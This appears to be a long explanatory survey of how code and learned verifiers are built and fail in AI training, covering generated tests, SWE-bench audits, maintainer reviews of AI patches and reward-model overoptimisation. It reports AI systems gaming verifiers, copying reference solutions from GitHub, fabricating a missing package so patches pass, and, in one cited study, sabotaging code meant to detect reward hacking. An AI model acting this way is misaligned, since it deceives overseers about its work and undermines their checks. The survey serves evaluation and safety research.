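Human-written tests were still better in both direct comparisons. On APPS, using ten ATGen tests to choose among programs gave a correct one 35.0% of the time, against 38.3% with human tests. Using more than ten ATGen tests didn't help. Li and colleagues think this is because training rewards the model for finding a single strong test. If so, further tests from the same model mostly repeat one another, which violates the independence assumption in both formulas. On LiveCodeBench, Xu and colleagues' untrained 7B model reached 43.0% with its own tests, 46.0% with the few public tests supplied with the problems, and 46.2% with both.

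### Filtering tests within a budget

When a generated test rejects a program that everyone believed was right, either the test or the program could be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had to decide which was wrong for hundreds of thousands of tests. They wanted to train models to write faster programs, which is risky with weak tests because a program can pass them and run very fast by skipping part of the work. The existing tests for their contest problems were often too weak, and in 81 of 257 sampled problems they accepted more than 5% of wrong submissions.

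Their method relies on the many human submissions to each problem:

1. A model writes ten small programs that generate inputs, and each of these produces 15 inputs.
2. Up to ten human solutions believed to be right run on each set of 15. The system keeps the set only if at least two of them give identical outputs throughout.
3. The system removes tests that too many right submissions fail or can't finish in time. For correctness tests, the limits are 40% for failures and 20% for timeouts.
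4. It drops the whole problem if the remaining tests reject more than 25% of the right submissions or still pass more than 5% of the wrong ones.

The 25% limit effectively caps how many right solutions can be wrongly rejected. Before filtering, the new tests reduced the average share of wrong submissions that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%, but also reduced the share of right submissions that passed from nearly 100% to 90%. If one attempt in ten is right, the precision formula gives an increase from about 57% to 83% for these averages. That would be a good trade for training if the rejected right programs weren't concentrated on a few problems, but the tests for 20 of the 257 problems rejected more than half of the right submissions.

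The researchers inspected individual problems to find out why:

| Outcome | Wrong submissions that passed | "Right" submissions that passed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean gain | 32.9% → 0% | 100% → 98.3% | The three newly rejected submissions had real bugs |
| No effect | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | The original tests were already good enough |
| Useful strictness | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.7% | The new tests found real bugs in submissions labelled right |
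| Tests too slow | 5.3% → 0% | 100% → 11.8% | Most right programs couldn't finish in time |
| Invalid test | 27.6% → 0% | 100% → 48.0% | An input broke the rules of the problem |

The invalid test looks almost as good as the clean gain when judged only by the wrong submissions. The researchers could see the damage only because they also had programs that were probably right. A fixed budget for how many of those programs the tests may reject is still a crude way to decide which problems to keep. It can discard a hard problem because most of the "right" submissions share a real bug, or keep a problem whose tests wrongly reject a fifth of good solutions.

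Better tests alone didn't produce fast programs, so the reward also mattered. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded only speed, the model ended up writing no correct programs. The best results came from rewarding only programs that were both correct and fast enough. With this reward, the share of a 32-billion-parameter model's programs that were correct and at least as fast as the median human submission rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 70%.

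### What models learn from incomplete checks

A model can learn the wrong thing even from a sound test suite. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "trains carrying a red car go east". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle. Some models listed the eastbound trains instead, which earned full marks. A few lists were written in the form of a rule, so a person reading quickly might have mistaken them for real rules.

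The researchers detected these answers by renaming the trains and checking each answer again, since a real rule still works with new names and a list of the old ones doesn't. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models that had not been through RLVR never gave such lists, while the GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had, gave them repeatedly. Of 498 such answers, 458 came from the harder half of the puzzles. As pessimists would expect, GPT-5-mini produced more of these false positives when it reasoned more, with none at its lowest level of reasoning effort, 32 at the middle level and 84 at the highest.

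The models in this comparison differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the researchers also trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. With the original verifier, a gap between its score and the stricter score opened partway through training and kept growing. The gap stayed near zero when renaming was built into the verifier. This is good evidence that the incomplete check caused the behaviour and that repairing the check prevented it, though only for one type of puzzle with a known flaw. For software, a held-out check on fresh inputs can do a similar job.

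The damage may also spread beyond the task, as in Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had already reported a similar effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and in 12% of trials tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like conversations but not in some longer tasks where it acted on its own.

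The model had learned about cheating in advance, and the researchers chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour seems to depend partly on whether the model learns to treat its cheating as breaking the rules.

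### When nobody has a reference solution

CURE, ATGen, the two-stage method and Chambon and colleagues' filters all used trusted programs or trusted tests. Someone writing a new kind of program usually has neither. One consequence is that they can't audit the tests, because mutation testing has to start from a correct program. NVIDIA withholds the reference designs for CVDP, another hardware benchmark, so that models can't train on them. As a result, Bhadra found no usable reference design among the 302 tasks inspected and couldn't measure the quality of the benchmark's tests.

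One possible workaround is to train a tester on problems that have references and use it on those that don't. Wang and colleagues used a trained CURE tester to supply the rewards for another model. After 150 training steps, that model had improved about as much as one trained on human-verified tests. This is encouraging, but the problems were similar to those the tester had learned from. The run was also short, and in the train puzzles the gap between the two scores appeared only partway through training.

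The other way is to rely on agreement among programs. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write programs and tests without any reference solutions or trusted tests. The system runs every program on every test, picks out a group of programs that behave consistently, and treats them as probably right. Programs in that group earn a reward. A test earns a reward if a program from the group passes it, and a further reward if it catches bugs planted in that program.

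This procedure can go wrong when the programs share a mistake. Suppose most of a model's leap-year functions omit the rule about centuries. The group then consists of these faulty functions, and the unsound test that calls 1900 a leap year earns a reward for agreeing with them. The test also does well on mutation testing. If the planted bug reverses the comparison in `y % 4 == 0`, the altered copy classifies 1900 as a non-leap year and fails the test, so the reward for discrimination reinforces the original mistake.

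On average, though, agreement works better than this example suggests. Without labelled examples, the method improved a 7-billion-parameter coding model's programs by 14.5% and its tests by 15.6%, both relative to its starting performance. This may be partly because the researchers first removed problems where nearly all the programs passed or nearly all failed. This filtering keeps training stable but also removes many of the problems where a model most needs outside help.

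Fan and colleagues found that the rule for picking the group became less accurate as training changed the programs and tests. They corrected it with as few as ten labelled examples, which raised the two gains to 21.6% and 24.3%, close to what training with trusted tests achieved. Labelling ten examples takes little work, so a lack of reference solutions doesn't have to prevent progress on problems like these.

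The examples recalibrate the rule, but they can't reveal a mistake that nearly every program and test shares on another problem. With a trusted reference, a failed test shows that a program is wrong on that input, and developers can use more computing to look for such inputs. Without one, it shows only that the program disagrees with the others, and more computing can measure that disagreement very precisely without showing which side is right.

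## Is code that passes its tests fit for use?

A program can give the right output for every input and still be badly written. Other programmers may have to read, extend and fix it for years, and tests measure almost nothing about how easy that will be. Open-source projects are a good place to study the difference between correct code and well-written code because their maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it.

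Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in 12 Python projects. A model gets the problem report and a copy of the project from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The verifier runs the tests from the project's own fix and older tests that should still pass. These tests avoid the particular weaknesses of generated ones because people wrote them, but those people only meant to check one specific fix.

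### What maintainers thought of AI patches

In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, much as they would for a real contribution, and gave their main reason. METR counted patches that failed the tests as unacceptable, and a small check of such patches suggested that this was nearly always right.

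The 47 human patches served as a control. The projects had already merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%, so these decisions are quite noisy. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The models' test pass rates were still 24.2 percentage points higher, on average, than their adjusted acceptance rates, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, so a passing patch had roughly a 40% chance of acceptance.

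The adjustment is rough because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could easily be 13 points above or below 68%, which would put the gap anywhere between about 16 and 30 points, still large even at the low end.

Maintainers might have been rejecting good patches over minor issues, so METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable. It then counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and was rated more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores under it were still only about half their test scores.

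Some patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, which makes them ordinary false positives. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. The mix of problems changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

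Maintainers accepted a larger share of patches as test scores rose, so the higher scores did reflect better patches. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, among the leading models alone. The gap between test scores and acceptance rates matters more to anyone using the scores to forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had even odds of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had even odds of satisfying maintainers only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. Both estimates are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark take people a similar amount of time.

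METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, while human contributors normally revise their work. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some human patches, but they also ignored missing tests at METR's request, which made acceptance easier. The gap ranged across projects from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Today's models are much stronger than those METR tested, so the study's 24-point gap can't be used as an estimate for them.

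### Tests that accept wrong patches

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked how many passing patches don't work. They collected 11,041 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, written by the 30 highest-ranked AI agents, and used GPT-5 to generate stronger tests, partly by planting bugs that the original tests missed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

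One task concerns Django, a web framework. The patch has to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text with `str(passwd)`. Twenty-five AI patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test tried only the password "secret". They would fail for anyone whose password was stored as a number.

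Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They found that 47 had faulty logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger tasks in several programming languages, the same method lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

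The stronger tests also had errors. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where a new test required an incidental feature of the reference patch. Strengthening tests can introduce such errors because a model that writes them from a single correct solution can't always separate the features the task requires from incidental ones. For example, if the reference patch raises an error with a certain message, the model may write a test for that exact message, and the test will reject a patch that words the same error differently. Correct solutions often differ. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developers' own code.

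Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for those 53 tasks before calculating their results. Excluding the tasks instead would reduce the rejected patches to 1,683, still 15% of the total. The main finding is therefore fairly robust, but people had to read every task to establish that.

### Tests that reject right patches

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, later found that many of the benchmark's tests were too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and that 59.4% of those tasks had serious flaws. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model often failed. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and there may be more among those not reviewed.

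In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details of one specific implementation. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

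If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But a model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may mainly reflect more exposure to the answers.

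OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, and then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review, so automated audits may be worse at noticing what a test suite leaves out.

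Overly strict tests make scores too low, while weak tests and memorized answers make them too high. Nobody has measured all three effects on the same set of patches, so the net error in a score of 80% is unknown.

Whether a test is too strict also depends on what a programmer should be able to infer. No programmer could guess the name `get_annotation`. It is more reasonable to expect a programmer to handle a numeric password, even one who has been told only to pass the password along. Many requirements fall between these two. Some benchmark builders add the missing requirement to the task description, while others expect the model to infer it.

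### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mostly chose to add the missing requirements. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. This table counts each task under its main defect:

| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | Rejects right solutions | 119 | 22 |
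| Instructions contradict the tests | Rejects right solutions | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | Rejects right solutions | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the answer | Makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Accepts wrong solutions | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Many of the repairs were technical, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire suite, so the total isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. A typical repair to the instructions concerned a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the folder's name. The models' code reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. None of the systems tried before the repair solved this task. After the engineers added a phrase about removing the `.app` ending, all five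 systems shown in the paper solved it.

To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the text alone. The rewrite went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This guards well against tests that are too strict, but it can't detect weak ones, since a correct solution passes those too.

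The engineers added one assertion but wrote no new tests, and they discarded the tasks whose tests they knew to be weak. In one of these tasks, a function for reading from a cache could return "false" every time and still pass. The audits found only 34 tasks with weak tests in the whole benchmark. But Yu and colleagues' tests exposed weaknesses in SWE-Bench Pro about as often as in SWE-bench Verified, where about half of the tasks were affected. V2 therefore probably still contains many weak tests.

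The repairs also addressed cheating. During the work, a leading model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. V2 gives the agent no internet access beyond the connection to its own model, and it grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, much like the separate workspace that Zeng and colleagues used for command-line tasks. When some agents couldn't download a software package, they fabricated one. Their patches passed in the original workspace but failed in the fresh copy, where the fake package didn't exist.

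On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks, all but four. The weakest of the 11 systems tested, based on Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. Scores range more widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%, on a subset of 51 tasks that several model families had failed. Every task is solved by at least one leading system, which is good evidence that the tests no longer make any task impossible. It is much weaker evidence that the accepted patches are correct, and no evidence that a maintainer would want them.

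### Turning reviewers' requests into tests

Tests can check some of what maintainers ask for. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 303 tasks from reviewers' comments on real code. Each task has a functional test for the bug and a constraint test for the reviewer's extra requirement. In one task, a program that exports data should raise an error when it meets a type of data it can't handle, instead of silently accepting it. Any suitable error passes the functional test, but the error message must also name the type to pass the constraint test.

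An AI agent made each task by planting a bug in another project where the reviewer's requirement also made sense. It then wrote the two tests and two repairs. The researchers kept the task only if one repair passed both tests and the other passed only the functional test. This shows that the requirement can be met and that a working fix doesn't automatically meet it.

Across four models, 644 repairs passed the functional tests, but 221 (34%) broke the constraint. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 74.9% of tasks when judged by the functional tests alone and 52.8% when repairs also had to satisfy the constraint. The models had received the constraint in writing, so unstated preferences can't explain the violations. Without the written constraint, GPT-5.5's score on both criteria together fell to 41.3%.

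Writing the constraint down also lowered the share of bugs that the other three models fixed, by between 3.3 and 9.9 percentage points. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of that difference may be chance.

He and colleagues selected tasks in which a natural fix would break a reviewer's rules, so the 34% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary patches do. They also left out requests about naming, formatting, documentation and anything else that an automatic test can't settle. Maintainers' complaints about code quality include such requests, so SWE-Gate covers only part of what METR's reviewers cared about.

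### Grading whether a patch could be merged

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to cover the rest. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain, the benchmark combines several kinds of check:

| What it grades | How |
|---|---|
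| Whether the patch works | Hidden tests, which a language model may adapt to the patch's own function names and wording |
| Whether the project still builds and follows its formatting rules | The project's own commands |
| Whether the model's tests are any good | Running them on the original faulty code, where they must fail |
| Whether the patch changes only what it should | Limits on the files and number of lines it may touch |
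| Whether the code is well written | A language model with written criteria |

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that failing any one of them would prevent a merge. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

One FrontierCode task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output is identical, so ordinary tests would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the patch scored zero, although a human contributor could have fixed it within minutes of a reviewer's comment. A low score on FrontierCode therefore doesn't mean most of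 the work is useless.

Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately incomplete solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Cognition reports that the benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than that of the original SWE-Bench Pro. It also keeps the tasks private, which makes them harder to memorise. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives zero to any run flagged for looking up a solution online.

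Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes requirements that the prompt never states. If a prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring piece of code, for example, the model should fix both. These are the best scores of six models, next to their results on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro where Dan and colleagues tested the same model:

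| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 96.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 97.5% |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a higher score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

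GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 score almost the same on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but GPT-6 Astra scores more than twice as high on FrontierCode 2.0. Part of this gap must come from FrontierCode's tasks, which are different and probably harder, so the table can't show how much comes from its judging quality as well as function. The results do suggest that models with nearly perfect test scores can still differ greatly in how well they handle less clearly specified work.

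FrontierCode's grades rest on maintainers' judgement, but Lu and colleagues report no experiment in which maintainers reviewed the graded patches blind, as they did in METR's experiment. Without one, we don't know what share of the patches scoring above zero a maintainer would merge, or how many of those scoring zero would be acceptable in practice.

FrontierCode's grades would probably disagree with some maintainers' decisions. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so even a perfect record of one maintainer's standards would often conflict with another's decision. FrontierCode also seems stricter than real projects. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition says that its audits frequently found subtle problems in the original changes, so some code that maintainers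 accepted would presumably fail. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. The share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least 45.5%, because a patch that clears them can still lose points on other criteria.

### What happens after a merge

All these benchmarks judge what a model produces by itself, but at most companies people steer the model and review its work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study by He and others, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm undid after merging didn't rise.

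This is encouraging evidence that companies can use AI to work faster without a large increase in broken code. Developers often quickly revert changes that crash a product or corrupt data, so a sharp drop in quality would probably have led to more reverts. The result is also compatible with METR's, because METR judged single attempts that nobody could revise, while these developers could correct a model's work before proposing a change and again after a reviewer's comments.

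The number of failures can grow even if the reversion rate stays the same. A hypothetical firm that merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them has 20 reversions a month. If it doubles its output at the same rate, it has 40, and users may care more about that number than about the percentage.

The rate also misses most of the problems that METR's maintainers objected to. Developers seldom undo a change because it is verbose or duplicates an existing function, and they often fix a small bug with another change instead of reverting. A bug like the one with numeric passwords could go unnoticed for years. Developers may even revert less often as code gets worse, because a change is harder to undo once other code depends on it.

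Reviewers also affect the reversion rate, since a firm can revert only what it has merged. Careful reviewers could keep the rate steady by catching more bad changes, though this would take more of their time. Overloaded reviewers might approve changes they would once have questioned, and some of the resulting problems would never lead to a reversion.

The number of changes is an even less reliable measure because the firm had made output a target. A developer under pressure to propose twice as many changes can split one piece of work into two, and smaller changes are probably less likely to need undoing. That would raise output and hold down the reversion rate without improving the software. To find out whether AI-written code is fit for use, someone would have to follow comparable pieces of work for a year or more, counting the bugs users report and the hours other programmers spend changing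 the code.

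## Can learned verifiers withstand optimisation?

Test suites cannot assess medical advice or the readability of code, so the automatic check for such work is usually a learned verifier. Learned verifiers often agree well with human judgements of ordinary answers, but staying accurate while another model is trained against them is much harder.

### How a model learns to grade

The early work, now mainly of historical interest, was in mathematics. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and others at OpenAI had a language model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school-level word problems. A program marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict the mark. A verifier of this kind outputs a probability $v$ that an answer is right, and the usual training loss is

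$$L = -\big[\,y\log v + (1-y)\log(1-v)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer that the verifier rates at 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that it rates at 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Cobbe's team then used the verifier to choose among new solutions. Results improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to about 400, then began to fall. They suspected that larger searches found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

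In 2023, Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI trained a verifier to predict whether each step of a solution was right, so that it could catch bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. They trained it on about 800,000 steps labelled by people. A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, so ten steps rated 95% each give about 60%. Choosing the solution with the highest score gave a right solution for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a verifier trained on final answers. But labelling steps is expensive, and few tasks outside mathematics divide into steps that are clearly right or wrong.

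For many open-ended questions, nobody can mark an answer simply right or wrong, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. A reward model learns from such pairs. If $r(x,y_w)$ is its score for the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $r(x,y_l)$ its score for the other one, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

A pair in which the preferred answer scores two points higher has a loss of 0.13, and a tie has a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change it. A reward model trained this way can rank answers, but its scores don't show whether the best one is any good.

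Many newer verifiers are general-purpose language models that write out some reasoning before they give a grade. Developers often supply a rubric that gives each criterion a weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the judge's verdicts like this:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

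Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds. Negative weights are for things an answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for naming the main side effect and −2 for advising the patient to stop another medicine. An answer that gives the dose, omits the side effect and avoids the bad advice scores $(5+0+2)/10 = 0.7$.

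### Beyond mathematics and code

Checking extends most easily to questions that have a reference answer but no fixed wording. Su and colleagues use a small verifier that compares free-form answers with references and gives the probability that an answer is right, rather than a pass or fail. They found that rule-based checkers can do worse as the training data grows to cover more subjects.

If there is a reference answer, developers may not need a verifier at all. In the method of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, called VeriFree, the model writes some reasoning $z$, and the training program then computes how probable the reference answer $y^*$ has become. Training maximises the average of this probability:

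$$J = E_{z}\big[\,\pi(y^*\mid x, z)\,\big]$$

A model can be trained without a learned verifier by rewarding each piece of reasoning with the probability that the model then gives to the reference answer. This probability equals the average reward the model would get if its sampled answers scored 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If the reference answer has a probability of 60% after one piece of reasoning and 10% after another, training favours the first. There is no verifier to fool and no second model to keep in memory. The drawback is that the reference is a single string, so if it is "myocardial infarction", the probability that the model gives to "heart attack" doesn't count towards the reward.

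Many requests have no reference answer, but a model can turn them into a checklist. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues give the example of a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, ending with "Happy reading!" A reply that omits the books' authors meets four of the five requirements and scores 0.8. They trained Command R7B, a small model, on about 56,000 such prompts, with another model as the judge. They ran the final test on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly, so the improvement isn't just in the judge's scores.

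*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves a judge without training it. A judge that gives whole-number grades often gives two answers the same grade, which happened in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The method instead averages all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60% probability to 14 and 40% to 15, the grade is 14.4. The method also averages over repeated gradings and over several criteria.

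| Method | Tasks | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier with reference answers | Free-form questions in many subjects | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger | 8.6% better |
| VeriFree | General knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics | Training with a verifier model | Equal or better |
| Checklist rewards | Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.9% before this training | 85.0% |
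| LLM-as-a-Verifier | Telling successful from failed command-line attempts | 73.1% with the coarsest scale | 77.5% with the finest scale |

The first comparison is with an off-the-shelf model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verifier. The checklist result is easier to interpret because Dash and colleagues also trained the model with IFEval-style exact checks, which raised it to 88.9%. Training with the imperfect judge therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement that training with the exact checks did.

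The quality of both the judge and the checklist mattered. The model hardly improved when the untrained Command R7B served as the judge. With a better judge, it scored 75.1% partway through training using checklists written by Command R7B, and 82.4% using checklists written by the stronger DeepSeek R1. Checklists mainly helped a weaker judge. With a judge of 20 billion parameters, the final score was 3.4 points higher using a checklist than grading the whole reply at once, but with a judge of 120 billion the two methods scored about the same.

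Kwok and colleagues' verifier still has room to improve. At least one system on a public leaderboard had solved each of 98.9% of the tasks in their command-line benchmark, but choosing attempts with the verifier solved only 86.5%. Even with three criteria averaged, the verifier picked the wrong attempt in more than one comparison in five. They also used its scores as training rewards. A robot-control model needed about 1.8 times as many trials with a simple success signal as with these scores, but in mathematics the ratio was only about 1.1.

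### How true quality rises and then falls

None of these results shows how long the gains last. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave the standard answer in 2022, using models that are now very old. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against one of the smaller models and measured true quality with the large one.

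They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's behaviour and its original behaviour. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The gain in true quality followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

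The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much optimisation helps at first and $\beta$ is how quickly the reward model's errors take over. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n gives:

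| Answers | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The decline is slow at first, and someone who tried only 10 and 100 answers would see no sign of it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak in true quality, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. In the simplest case of selection error, where scoring errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, true quality would never fall. Because it did fall, the errors must have depended on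 quality, not followed a bell curve, or both.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

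Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They proved that in an idealised setting, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. More data can, but very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt.

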